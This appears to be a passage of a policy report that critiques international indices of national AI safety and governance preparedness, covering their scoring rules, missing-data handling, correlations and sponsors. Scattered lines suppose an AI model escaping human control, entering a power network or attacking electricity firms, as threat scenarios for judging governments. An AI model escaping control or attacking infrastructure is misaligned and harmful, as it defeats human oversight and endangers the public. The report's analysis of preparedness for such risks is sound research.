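The index credits 17 countries with at least one law or framework related to AI safety. Most of the laws are about cybersecurity or harmful material online, as the team acknowledges. The American entry is a 2015 Senate bill on sharing information about cyber threats, Britain's is the Online Safety Act, and China's is the Cybersecurity Law. Such laws could help in an AI-assisted cyberattack, but none of the three required developers to test models for dangerous capabilities.

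The list omits the EU's AI Act, although it had become law in 2024. It credits France and the Netherlands with no laws, and Germany with a national statute on information security. The World Internet Conference's study has the opposite problem, because several EU members can earn credit for the same European law. A compiler who scores only national governments has to leave out EU law, count it more than once, or find a way to divide the credit.

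The *Global Index for AI Safety* is also inconsistent about which countries have both a law and a framework. It names nine, including New Zealand but not Singapore, yet its own list shows only a framework for New Zealand and both for Singapore. If the scores contain the same mistake, it could have moved either country by several places in the ranking.

#### Incidents, papers and meetings

Under the first pillar, a country with more AI safety incidents gets a lower score. For the incident figures, the team used a method based on percentiles instead of the min-max formula. Such a method generally depends on a country's position among the others, so one very high count does not push the other countries' scores together. Recorded AI incidents of every kind rose from 366 in 2022 to 7,979 in the first ten months of 2024. Some of that increase may come from closer attention to AI, and a country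 whose press reports few failures could look safer than it is.

The team searched for AI safety papers using keywords it drew from the first International AI Safety Report with help from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The topics range from privacy and bias to the control of AI agents. China produced 28.8% of the papers and the United States 28.1%. Singapore had the largest share of its AI research on safety, at 9.1%, followed by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

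For international participation, the team checked ten activities, including the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, two statements on military AI and three meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. The United States took part in all ten, Britain and Canada in nine, and China in seven. Several countries, including Russia, South Africa and Sweden, earned credit only for a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Individual scientists and other public figures signed that statement, so it required no action from governments.

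#### The existential-safety pillar

The sixth pillar concerns the most extreme harms. Government planning makes up 60% of it and company strategy 40%:

pillar score = 0.6 × government score + 0.4 × company score

The team found no government among the 40 with a strategy or plan for existential risks from AI. Every country therefore got zero for the larger part of its score, and could have scored at most 40 out of 100 even if its companies had perfect grades.

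The company part comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2024 grades for strategies on existential safety, which ranged from D+ for Anthropic to F for Meta, xAI and Zhipu. The team counted Google DeepMind as British, so the grades covered companies from three of the 40 countries. If Google DeepMind's D was worth 25 points out of 100, Britain would score 0.4 × 25, or 10, on the pillar. If all six pillars had equal weight, this would contribute less than two points to Britain's total of 74.6.

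The ranking therefore shows almost nothing about how well countries have prepared for the gravest risks. Because no country had a plan for them, the lack of one does not affect the order, and a reader who saw only the table of scores would not guess that the leading country had none. The written finding that planning was absent everywhere is more useful for judging preparedness than any of the 40 scores.

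The finding was also strict, because a testing programme did not count as a plan. Britain's institute, for example, was already testing whether models could act without human control, which is relevant to existential risk. China's new National Emergency Response Plan, which appeared in the same month as the index, would not clearly have changed the result, since it does not mention the loss of control of an AI model or any threat to human survival.

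Much of the rest is now out of date, because duties for frontier developers have since taken effect in California, South Korea and the EU. The scores describe early 2025, so they would be a poor guide to which country is best prepared at the end of 2026.

### A ranking for AI sentience

One recent ranking concerns possible harm to AI systems themselves. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) assesses how ready 31 jurisdictions are for the possibility that an AI system becomes sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or suffering. Policy and professional readiness each count for 20% of the score, while institutions, research, public discussion and the ability to adapt each count for 15%. Language models scored each jurisdiction against written criteria, and people then reviewed and revised the results over several rounds. The United Kingdom came first with only 49 points out of 100, helped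 by a 2022 law that created a committee on animal sentience. The European Union, scored separately from its members, had 46.75 and the United States 45.25. China was 21st with 29.35. All 31 jurisdictions scored higher on research than on professional readiness, so doctors, lawyers and journalists would probably have little guidance if a credible claim of AI suffering arose.

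## An assessment of 24 countries that refuses to rank them

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference published an assessment of how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. It gives each country a grade on each of 22 subjects, such as incident reporting, but no total score or rank.

Qiao Qian of Renmin University of China, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. Zeng had already led the AGILE Index and the Global Index for AI Safety, both of which gave countries numerical scores.

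The project had advice from many countries, but everyone in the writing group works for the World Internet Conference or a Chinese institution. The conference's founders include Alibaba, Tencent and China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, according to its account of a March drafting meeting (World Internet Conference, 2026). The assessment counts warnings from national emergency teams as evidence, so CNCERT helped to found an organisation that now grades work like its own. That is a reason to check China's grades carefully, and the published criteria make this easier.

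### How the grades work

The researchers divided governance readiness into six dimensions:

- institutions and organisation;
- technical safety and evaluation;
- verification and compliance;
- risk monitoring, early warning and response;
- accountability, including responsibility for AI agents and open-weight models;
- international coordination and capacity building.

These dimensions contain 22 indicators based on 130 yes-or-no items, which makes 3,120 judgements across the 24 countries. For these, the researchers relied mainly on laws, official notices, membership lists and other primary documents, and used news reports only to find leads.

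Laws and institutions counted only if they existed on 31 August 2026. For items about putting rules into practice, the researchers looked for a record of action since the start of 2024, such as a penalty, an exercise or a response to an incident, and did not count passing a law as enforcing it.

Rules also had to mention AI or deal with it specifically to count. This is stricter than the Global Index for AI Safety, which gave credit for general cybersecurity laws. The requirement avoids counting old laws as AI policy, but it also excludes some useful ones. For example, a general duty to report cyberattacks within hours would not count, although it would help in the hypothetical attack on the electricity firms.

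Each indicator has five tiers, from S at the top to D at the bottom. The researchers wrote conditions for each tier and gave each country the highest tier whose conditions it met, rather than adding up its yes answers. The table shows the conditions for incident reporting.

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, an arrangement for sharing information, and a published record of handling a specific incident; also either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident listed in a public database |
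| A | A reporting channel, a legal duty and a published record of handling an incident |
| B | A reporting channel, a legal duty or a sharing arrangement; or both a handling record and an official response to a listed incident |
| C | A handling record or an official response to a listed incident |
| D | Too little for tier C |

Suppose one country has a reporting channel, a legal duty to report incidents, an extension of that duty to near misses, and an arrangement for agencies to share what they learn. It meets four of the six items but gets a B because it has published no record of handling an incident. A second country has only a channel, a duty and one published record. It meets three items but gets an A, even though adding up the items would have put the first country ahead.

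The conditions favour reporting systems that officials have used, which is sensible because an untried channel may not work. But a country that has had no incidents cannot show that it handled one, and may stay at B for that reason alone. Tier B is also so broad that a country with only an online reporting form would get the same grade as the first country in the example.

Conditions like these involve value judgements, just as the weights in a ranking do. For example, a country with no scheme for registering AI systems or algorithms cannot rise above C for keeping track of AI systems, however many audits it carries out. Readers can at least see this choice and dispute whether registration should matter that much.

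### Strong institutions, weak controls

The World Internet Conference treats tiers S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". The table sorts eight of the 22 indicators by the task they mainly serve.

| Task | Indicator | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Prevention | Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
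| Prevention | Adversarial testing and tests of whole systems | Fewer than 40% |
| Prevention | Controls on deployment | About a fifth |
| Detection | Risk monitoring | About two-thirds |
| Detection | Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | About a quarter |
| Response and recovery | Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Response and recovery | Cross-border notification and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |

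The assessment covers only 24 countries, so each one accounts for about four percentage points. The difference between a fifth and a quarter is probably a single country, so the order of the lowest results means little. The gap between two-thirds and a quarter is about ten countries, which is harder to dismiss.

To reach tier A for monitoring, a country needs an official body responsible for AI risks, a published risk report, and either regular reports or a recent warning. These help officials follow general trends, but they would not reveal that an escaped model was inside a particular power network.

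Countries did worst on deployment controls, one of the eight areas assessed. Both top tiers require that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, with legal or official arrangements behind it. The American order against Fable 5 is the kind of action the researchers were looking for. Decisions by privacy, consumer and competition authorities also count, so a country might earn part of its grade by restricting a chatbot that mishandled personal data. That would be real enforcement, but weak evidence that the country could stop a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

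The result for emergency response has a similar weakness. A country can reach tier A with an emergency plan that covers AI, a coordination arrangement, and one exercise or real incident. The incident can be of any severity, so dealing with a deepfake fraud could count. Perhaps ten countries have such arrangements, but the grade does not show how many could cope with a model attacking their electricity supply.

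The criteria for cross-border work are more demanding. Belonging to an international network of emergency teams earns only a C. For Tier A, a country must have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and must either have an information-sharing agreement that covers AI or have issued a warning or guidance jointly with a foreign body. Fewer than 30% of the countries met this standard, although more than half had stable arrangements for taking part in international governance.

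About a third of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for AI agents, including limits on what an agent may do and ways to trace its actions. A country can reach tier A only if its regulators have acted on a specific agent product. A public warning is enough, so China's warnings about OpenClaw would count.

The researchers also linked some indicators to particular kinds of risk. For catastrophic and existential risks, they chose safety research, adversarial testing, deployment controls, independent verification, and cross-border notification and exercises. For each of these five, fewer than half the countries had stable arrangements, though safety research came close to half. The list is only a selection, but it omits national emergency response, which a government would need if prevention failed.

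### Rich and poor countries

The 13 high-income countries did best overall, especially in institutional rules, safety research, model evaluation and compliance. The eight upper-middle-income countries had made progress in institutions and in monitoring and response, but were weaker in accountability and international coordination. This group includes both China and countries such as Thailand and Mexico that have no comparable AI industry, so its average is a poor guide to any one member.

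The poorest group consists of Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Its overall level was similar to that of the upper-middle-income group, though it was weaker in technical evaluation and accountability. But if one of the three countries moved from B to A on an indicator, the group's share of stable arrangements would rise by 33 percentage points, compared with about eight points for the same change in the high-income group.

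Three countries cannot represent all poorer states. When choosing their sample, the researchers also considered how much public information was available, so they may have passed over governments that publish little. If those governments also have weak institutions, the results make poorer countries look better prepared than they are. The World Internet Conference warns against extending its findings to countries it did not assess.

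### When no evidence counts as no

The researchers recorded "no" for an item if they found no evidence of it in the sources they had listed. They acknowledge that an arrangement may exist even if they could not find it, but this does not change the tier. For example, a country that has held emergency exercises but keeps them secret is also recorded as "no".

Countries that publish more can earn higher grades without being better prepared. This probably affects the grades of the United States, which runs classified tests of frontier models, and China, which may have held exercises it has not disclosed. The methodology of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) describes the same problem, in which countries' publication rules and openness affect how much evidence researchers find. That index also does not test whether governance measures work.

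Schwab and colleagues handled missing evidence more carefully in their study of twenty jurisdictions. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had searched the official sources and an outside expert had reviewed the results and named nothing further. Otherwise they marked the subject as uncertain and investigated it again. Their five researchers searched in English or in languages they knew well, and chose jurisdictions partly to fit those languages.

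The World Internet Conference does not describe a language rule of this kind, although its sample includes Ethiopia, Thailand, Türkiye and Vietnam. A search that depends on translations or English-language websites could easily miss a local regulation or a short official notice. The researchers recorded the title, date and web address of the evidence for each judgement but did not include these records in the report, so an outsider who doubted a grade would have to repeat the search.

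The assessment leaves out military uses of AI, which limits its use for judging preparedness for emergencies. In some countries, the armed forces or intelligence agencies are the most capable of tracing an attack. Schwab and colleagues also excluded defence, because so many of its rules are secret that researchers cannot tell a missing rule from an unpublished one. That is a good reason not to grade military preparedness from public documents, but a country with a low grade may still have strong military capacity.

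Shared law distorts the comparison in a different way, because France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the same EU regulations. About six countries had stable arrangements for incident reporting. If those three were among them, about half of the apparent successes would depend partly on the same EU law. Each country would still need its own record of handling incidents, but the three governments would not have decided independently to require reports.

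State and local rules can also count, with a note of where they apply. The United States can therefore earn credit for California's requirement to report critical safety incidents. If Congress overrode the California law without replacing it, the US grade could fall even though federal law had never imposed such a requirement.

### The case for profiles

The World Internet Conference presents its grades as profiles, with separate results for each country, in a chart that lists countries alphabetically within each income group. An official can see which tier the country reached on an indicator, then look up the conditions for the next one. For instance, a country graded B for incident reporting because it lacks a legal duty to report needs a different remedy from one that has the duty but no record of applying it.

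A country's tier depends only on what that country has done, unlike a score rescaled against other countries. If the researchers keep the same conditions in later editions of their planned annual series, a move from B to A will mean that the country has added or used something specific.

Publicity about Zeng's earlier indices shows how a rank can distract from such details. In a foreword to the Global Index for AI Safety, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance (2025) wrote that the aim was not to label countries as paragons or laggards. The index still published ranks, and Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* led with the country's rank, although it had earned less than half of the possible points.

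The first AGILE Index attracted similar coverage. Asia News Network's *AI index ranking reflects China’s strength in AI governance* (2024) emphasised that China ranked second among 14 countries, with 68.5 points to slightly over 70 for the United States. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) argued that such an index is valuable mainly because it reveals gaps, such as a strong strategy with weak enforcement.

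Withholding totals has drawbacks, though. A voter or journalist can understand that a country has fallen from fifth to twelfth, but may not read 22 grades to find out whether it has become safer. Governments can also quote their best grades and ignore the others, and readers have no overall result to check them against. Researchers who want to test whether prepared countries do better in real incidents must first decide which grades to use and how to combine them.

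Readers could still rank the countries by turning the letters into numbers, with five points for S and one for D, and adding up each row of the chart. This would treat the step from D to C on public consultation as equal to the step from A to S on emergency response, which few emergency planners would accept. The researchers did something similar to compare income groups, pooling the grades within each dimension and counting every indicator equally. The statement that high-income countries are better prepared "overall" therefore depends on some of the same assumptions as a ranking.

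For preparedness, a profile of separate grades is still a better basic result than a total. The tasks differ enough that a government needs to know which one it would fail. Readers who want a total can calculate it from the grades, which they couldn't recover if only the total were published.

### Oxford's alternative: asking people inside the country

The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) at the University of Oxford has developed a method that countries can use to assess themselves with help from its researchers. GCSCC's *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026) lists 59 indicators in ten areas, with no scores or ranks. More than 200 experts contributed over two years, and the centre tried the method in three countries.

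During the pilot phase, officials, regulators, companies, academics and civil society groups discussed the questions in a one-day workshop, according to Cybil Portal's *National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric*. The Oxford researchers led the discussion, which produced a summary of strengths and challenges. The second trial took place in Cyprus in March 2025 at the invitation of the national Digital Security Authority, according to GCSCC's *Advancing AI Cybersecurity Readiness*.

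Some of the questions assess practical capacity better than a search of public documents can. For example, an engineer from an electricity firm could point out in the workshop that nobody has tested the backups, even if the government's published plan looks complete. One question is whether the national systems for handling cyber incidents have the resources and up-to-date abilities to manage AI risks. Another is whether crisis plans account for those risks and include coordination between the main organisations. The metric also covers defence and intelligence agencies, which the World Internet Conference largely leaves out.

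Several other questions are easier to satisfy because they ask only whether a country has "considered" something, such as how AI tools might help its emergency teams. Participants may also hesitate to criticise an agency that regulates their company or invited the researchers. Because the groups in different countries may judge themselves by different standards, their answers are a poor basis for comparison.

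The Oxford metric is also narrower. It mainly covers AI-assisted attacks and the security of AI systems, with some wider problems such as disinformation. It would be useful for protecting the electricity firms, but it has no indicator for whether a government could stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model or shut down one that had escaped.

The two methods could be used to check each other. GCSCC's web page *National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* lists work in Mongolia, Cyprus and Mexico, but only Mexico is among the 24 countries. If Mexican officials described working arrangements for AI incidents that the World Internet Conference had recorded as missing, the difference would give a first estimate of how much the public evidence omits.

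## Whether the rankings agree and survive changes of method

If several rankings measured the same quality well, they would put countries in much the same order. In November 2025 Levy Yeyati tested this by comparing seven indices. The correlation between pairs averaged 0.47 among five of them: Oxford Insights' index of government readiness, the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, Tortoise Media's index of AI capacity, Stanford's AI Vibrancy Tool and the OECD's Going Digital toolkit, which covers digital technology in general. Adding the AGILE Index and the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered the average to 0.33.

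### What a correlation of 0.47 means

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one set that the other can account for. The square of 0.47 is 0.22, so a typical index accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in another.

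That does not mean the indices agree 47% of the time. Suppose someone picks two countries at random and asks whether both indices put the same one ahead. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the answer depends on the correlation r:

chance of agreement = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The chance is 50% with no correlation and 66% with a correlation of 0.47. The table shows the formula's results for some of the pairs that Levy Yeyati compared.

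| Pair of indices | Correlation | Estimated chance of agreeing on which of two countries is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 | 88% |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 | 84% |
| IMF and AGILE | 0.72 | 76% |
| Oxford Insights and AGILE | 0.50 | 67% |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 | 60% |
| Tortoise and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 | 52% |
| Stanford and responsible AI | −0.44 | 35% |

The average includes two pairs of indices that agree closely. Oxford Insights and the IMF both look at public institutions and digital infrastructure, while Tortoise and Stanford both look at research and the AI industry. The other eight pairs among the first five indices average about 0.36.

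Some disagreement is to be expected because the indices were designed to measure different things. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) describes the main indices as focusing on particular dimensions of AI, sectors or regions. India's results still differ in newer editions. TelecomLive's *India’s AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* contrasts the country's 27th place in Oxford Insights' 2025 index with its place in Stanford's top three. Both results could be right, because a country can have many AI researchers and a middling civil service.

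### Rank spreads that depend on the length of the list

Levy Yeyati also measured the gap between each country's best and worst rank. It was 4 places for the United States, 31 for China and 61 for India. These gaps are hard to compare because the indices cover between 36 and more than 170 countries, so the lowest possible rank varies from index to index.

A fairer measure is the percentage of the other countries in the index that rank higher. It is 0% for first place and 100% for last. The table uses the ranks in the study's appendix, which lists the United States as 17th on Stanford's tool. That is evidently a misprint for first, since the American score is more than twice that of China in second place.

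| Country | Highest standing | Lowest standing | Spread in places | Spread in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st of 183 (Oxford Insights) | 5th of 44 (OECD) | 4 | 9 |
| China | 1st of 40 (AGILE) | 11th of 44 (OECD) | 31 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 4th of 138 (responsible AI) | 15th of 44 (OECD) | 12 | 30 |
| India | 4th of 36 (Stanford) | 34th of 40 (AGILE) | 61 | 76 |
| Estonia | 5th of 174 (IMF) | 32nd of 36 (Stanford) | 30 | 86 |

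By this measure, the indices' rankings differ more for Britain than for China, and most of all for Estonia. India's ranks varied widely because it placed 65th on the IMF index, but that still puts it ahead of more than 60% of the other countries. Relative to the number of countries ranked, its worst result is 34th out of 40 on the AGILE Index.

Percentages only partly solve the problem, because the shorter lists leave out most poor countries. Estonia's 32nd place out of 36 on Stanford's tool is therefore a better result than it looks. The short lists also lower the correlations, because nearly every index puts rich countries far ahead of very poor ones, and leaving out the very poor ones removes the part of the ranking on which the compilers agree.

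A later study with a broader sample found much more agreement. *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, by Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, compared Oxford Insights' 2023 index with four other measures across about 149 countries, and the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.89. The two studies had only one pair of published indices in common, Oxford Insights and the IMF, and their results for it were fairly close, at 0.93 in the earlier study and 0.86 in the later one. The choice of indices and countries therefore explains much of the conflict between the two studies.

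Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93. This statistic estimates how consistently a group of measures moves together. For n measures with an average correlation of r, its standard form is

alpha = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of measures, even if they agree no better with one another. Levy Yeyati presents an average correlation of 0.47 as evidence of disagreement, but five indices with that average would have an alpha of 0.82, above the 0.7 that researchers commonly accept.

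Accuracy is only one possible explanation for high agreement. Two of the five measures, the UN's index of online government and the number of fixed broadband subscriptions, are not AI indices. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their measures overlap in content. If broadband subscriptions produce much the same order as an AI index, both may largely be measuring how developed a country is. That would help in judging how ready countries are to adopt AI, but not much in judging whether anyone could shut down an escaped model.

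Agreement is also uneven on governance, the part of these indices closest to preparedness. In Levy Yeyati's figures, Oxford Insights' scores for governance and ethics have a correlation of 0.85 with the IMF's scores for regulation and ethics, but only 0.15 with the AGILE Index's scores for governance instruments. Scores with similar labels can measure different things. Stanford's and the IMF's innovation scores have a correlation of 0.02, which may be partly because half of the IMF's innovation dimension concerns trade and the movement of capital and people.

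### How the combining rule decides the order

Even compilers who agreed on every indicator could produce different rankings from the same data. Suppose Country A scores 90 for prevention, 90 for detection and 10 for response, while Country B scores 65, 60 and 60. The table shows four ways to combine the three scores.

| Rule | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63.3 | 61.7 |
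| Geometric mean, with 50 added to each score first and subtracted at the end | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Geometric mean | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 60 |

Country A leads only on the arithmetic mean. Even there, Country B would move ahead if the weight on response rose slightly, from a third of the total to 36%, with the other two tasks sharing the rest equally.

It is tempting to conclude that the arithmetic mean is simply wrong for preparedness, but the best rule depends on the threat. Treat the scores as chances of success, and suppose that a disaster happens only if prevention fails and the country then fails either to detect the problem or to respond to it:

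chance of disaster = (1 − prevention) × (1 − detection × response)

For Country A this gives 0.10 × 0.91, or about 9%. For Country B it gives 0.35 × 0.64, or about 22%. Country A is safer despite its weak response because it rarely has to respond. But if the dangerous model comes from abroad, prevention may have no effect in either country. The chance of disaster is then 91% for Country A and 64% for Country B. Most governments face this second situation with frontier AI, so an average that hides a weak response is particularly misleading for them.

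The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* gives AI policy 60% of the weight, enabling conditions such as the rule of law 30%, and the work of civil society groups 10%. Statisticians tested the index by recalculating its ranking in 47 ways, changing how it rescales the data and how it weights and combines these three pillars. The top and bottom of the ranking barely moved, but the middle was much less stable. Norway stayed first throughout the published range.

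| Country | Published rank | Range under other methods |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6–11 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| South Korea | 37 | 37–44 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

China and South Africa are 35 places apart in the published ranking, yet their ranges mostly overlap. About a third of the 135 countries moved by more than ten places. Removing one indicator at a time had much less effect. Leaving out the most influential indicator, the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, changed countries' ranks by a total of 34 places.

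The published ranges are also narrower than the full test supports. They come from 15 of the 47 versions, all using arithmetic means, and exclude each country's highest and lowest rank. The audit found that geometric means changed the ranking most, even when 50 was added to every score to soften the effect. The makers left them out because many countries score zero on several topics, and a geometric mean penalises zeros heavily. That is reasonable while most governments have only begun to make policy, but for a reader who cares about such gaps, the published ranges are a minimum.

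A single judgement may have decided which country came first in the 2025 edition of the AGILE Index, where China scored 70.1 and the United States 69.9. Zeng and colleagues give a country 100 points for having a comprehensive AI law in force and 50 for having one in preparation, and they attribute the American fall mainly to the repeal of President Biden's executive order. The AI law score is one of three indicators in one of the index's 17 dimensions, but losing 50 points on it would lower a country's overall score by more than the 0.2 points that separate first place from second. The published scoring rules still list the United States as an example of a country that earns the full 100. If the team had scored it that way, the United States would probably have stayed first.

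### Filling the gaps in the data

A country's score also depends on how missing data are filled in. Suppose a country scores 80 and 70 on two indicators and has no data for a third. When there is no earlier figure to use, Zeng and colleagues fill the gap from the country's own results, which gives an average of 75. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* generally uses the average for countries in the same region and income group. If those countries average 40 on the missing indicator, the country's average would be about 63. Counting the gap as zero would give an average of 50.

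Each method makes an assumption that nobody can check from the data alone. Using a country's own average assumes that the country does equally well at things it does not measure, which could flatter a government that publishes only its successes. Using the neighbours' average can hide a country that is much better or worse than the rest of its region. The responsible-AI index describes its own method as preferable because that method at least fills a gap with figures on the same subject.

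The treatment of missing data made little difference to most countries' ranks in that index, whose outside data sources cover 96% of the countries on average. But Palestine, which lacked eight of the 15 outside indicators, and Antigua and Barbuda, which lacked five, both moved by at least ten places when the auditors counted gaps as zero.

### Does the Global Index for AI Safety measure safety?

A ranking can survive every change of formula and still lack construct validity, meaning that the index does not measure what it is supposed to measure. *Why AI readiness rankings are misleading India*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, asks, "Can automated systems be paused during crises without collapsing service delivery?" It argues that India, the United States and the EU are all less prepared on such points than their ranks imply.

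The *Global Index for AI Safety* deserves the closest check because it claims to measure preparedness itself. It ranks Denmark 37th out of 40 countries and Argentina 13th. The IMF's index measures readiness to adopt AI, so Denmark's second place there is only weak evidence against the low ranking. Denmark's first place on Oxford Insights' Resilience pillar is harder to reconcile with it, because that pillar includes preparation for new risks to safety and security. The AGILE Index, from the same Beijing team as the *Global Index for AI Safety*, places Denmark in the "first echelon" for the general quality of its government, digital systems and development.

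Denmark's low rank has some basis. The team found no Danish safety institute and no Danish participation in the ten international activities it checked. But it gave Denmark no credit for the EU's AI Act, for which Zeng and colleagues' AGILE Index gave EU members full marks five months later.

Argentina's rank depends heavily on its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which the index lists as a national AI safety institution. Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024), the order that created the unit, gives it the mission of using AI to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute crime. Its 11 functions include patrolling social media, running facial recognition on live camera footage, predicting crimes from past data, flying surveillance drones and defusing explosives with robots. One function, spotting malware and other cyberattacks, would help if electricity firms were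 attacked. None involves testing an AI system for danger. The unit is part of the ministry's cybercrime directorate, takes its members from the police and security forces, and was given no new budget.

That one classification could account for almost all of Argentina's 8.8-point lead over Denmark. If the index's six pillars count equally and the unit earned Argentina 50 points out of 100 for national institutions, it added 8.3 points to the total. Without those points, Argentina would have 19.6, the same as Colombia and half a point more than Denmark.

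Civil society groups saw the unit as a possible danger. In August 2024 Amnesty International Argentina, Access Now and five other organisations demanded information about it from the security minister, in CELS's *Solicitud de acceso a la información pública* (2024). An index based on human rights might deduct points for such a unit. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, for example, cuts a country's score by 4% to 10% if researchers document its government using AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks.

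The list of safety laws has similar problems. The *Global Index for AI Safety* names a bill for six of the 14 countries with an entry. Several of these bills later became law, but the list does not show which ones.

A more basic flaw is that recorded incidents lower a country's score, so a government that suppresses news of AI failures can look safer than one that publishes them. The index describes the incidents pillar as a measure of the pressure a country faces, and a country with many incidents may well be more exposed. But the pillar counts towards a total presented as readiness, which mixes exposure and secrecy with performance.

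The World Internet Conference, by contrast, gives its top grades for incident reporting only to countries that have published a record of handling an incident. The same openness can therefore lower a country's score in one assessment and raise its grade in another.

### Who makes an index and who pays for it

A sponsor can influence a ranking without changing any data, because the choice of indicators favours some countries. For example, the AGILE Index gives credit for open models, which favours China. Zeng and colleagues count 2,014 influential open models from China, about half the total for their 40 countries, and 995 from the United States. An index that gave the same weight to private investment would favour the United States just as strongly. Neither choice has to be dishonest, but researchers may more easily recognise the importance of strengths they see around them.

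The rankings do not consistently favour the home countries of the teams that produced them. The Beijing team, which had Chinese state funding, ranked China first on one index but third on the other. The Global Center on AI Governance ranked its home country, South Africa, 77th, almost the bottom of the range of ranks the country could have received.

Critics of indices can have interests too. Levy Yeyati proposes a new scorecard for Latin America and suggests that the Inter-American Development Bank help run the pilot. Levy Yeyati is affiliated with the bank, which published a revised version of the study in March 2026. Evidence that existing rankings conflict and undervalue Latin America strengthens the case for the new scorecard. The correlations are still useful, because other researchers can recalculate them from published scores. The claim of bias is weaker, because the region's low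 scores could reflect real weaknesses as well as faulty indicators. Latin American and Caribbean countries score about 9 points lower than others at similar income levels on Oxford Insights' index, and nearly 13 points lower on the responsible-AI index. Levy Yeyati accepts that the region lags even after allowing for flaws in the data.

### When governments work to the score

Governments sometimes pursue a high rank for its own sake, which Levy Yeyati calls investing "for the index". The clearest example is Saudi Arabia, whose 2024 strategy for data and AI aims to put the country among the world's top 15 in AI. Levy Yeyati cites anecdotal evidence that several Latin American governments published strategies, often in English, with almost no money to carry them out.

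The study's other examples are less convincing. For example, it suggests that good results on the IMF and AGILE indices reinforced the EU's ambition to regulate AI through the AI Act, but the European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, nearly three years before either index appeared.

Some scoring rules reward governments for publishing strategies and drafting laws. A government can earn full marks on three of the AGILE Index's four indicators for national strategies by publishing a strategy that covers skills and ethics. Only the fourth requires targets or a workable plan. The index also gives a draft law half as many points as one in force. The responsible-AI index gives drafts less credit. A draft gets one point for its type, compared with seven for a guideline and more than seven for a binding law.

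Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues examined whether publishing a national AI strategy leads to better government. They tracked the UN's measure of online government for up to three years before and after countries published their first strategy, and found small, statistically uncertain effects. Three years may be too short to see the benefits, and online services are a poor stand-in for emergency preparedness. Still, the result doesn't support treating a new strategy as proof of new ability.

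The World Bank's Doing Business report is a well-known warning about what can happen when governments try to raise their rank. Each year it ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. India's government set a target of reaching the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The report measured conditions only in Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in those two cities could raise the whole country's rank.

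The World Bank's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate irregularities in the data behind the Bank's Doing Business rankings. The firm reported in September 2021 that senior leaders had pressed staff over China's position in the 2018 edition, when the Bank was seeking more capital from its member governments. Staff first explored changes of method, such as including data from Hong Kong, and then altered some of China's figures, so China stayed in 78th place instead of falling to 85th. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. The Bank ended Doing Business. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive and by then led the IMF, rejected the findings about her role, and the IMF's board kept her in office.

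There is no public evidence that anyone has altered an AI ranking in this way. But small changes to a few figures were enough to prevent a seven-place drop in Doing Business, even though its team worked inside a large institution and had a detailed published method. Many AI indices depend on a small group of researchers to decide whether a document counts as a law or whether a police unit counts as a safety institute. Governments that want a better rank have a reason to dispute these decisions, and outsiders may never learn that they did.

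Levy Yeyati's alternative would reduce the temptation by having no world ranking. Each country would choose subjects that match its priorities, set the weights after public consultation and measure its own progress. This could work well for plans to use AI in farming or health care, but it suits preparedness less well because a government could leave out the emergency task it is weakest at.

### How the index makers reply

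The index reports mostly accept that ranks are imprecise but argue that the data are still useful. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* describes ranking as only one of its purposes, alongside showing each country's strengths and weaknesses, and advises readers to consult the evidence behind the scores. It treats the ranks' sensitivity to method as a guide to where the data need to improve, not as a weakness. It also describes a plan to give civil society more weight once better information about it is available.

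A World Bank blog post defends the IMF's index differently, arguing that a country ranked 80th may have little to learn from Singapore or Switzerland but a great deal from a similar country that does better than expected for its resources. It singles out Ghana, Rwanda and Viet Nam, among others. Comparing similar countries also removes some of the effect of wealth, which inflates agreement between indices. For emergency preparedness, the most useful comparisons might be between countries with the same kind of exposure, such as those that depend on foreign models and share a power grid with their neighbours.

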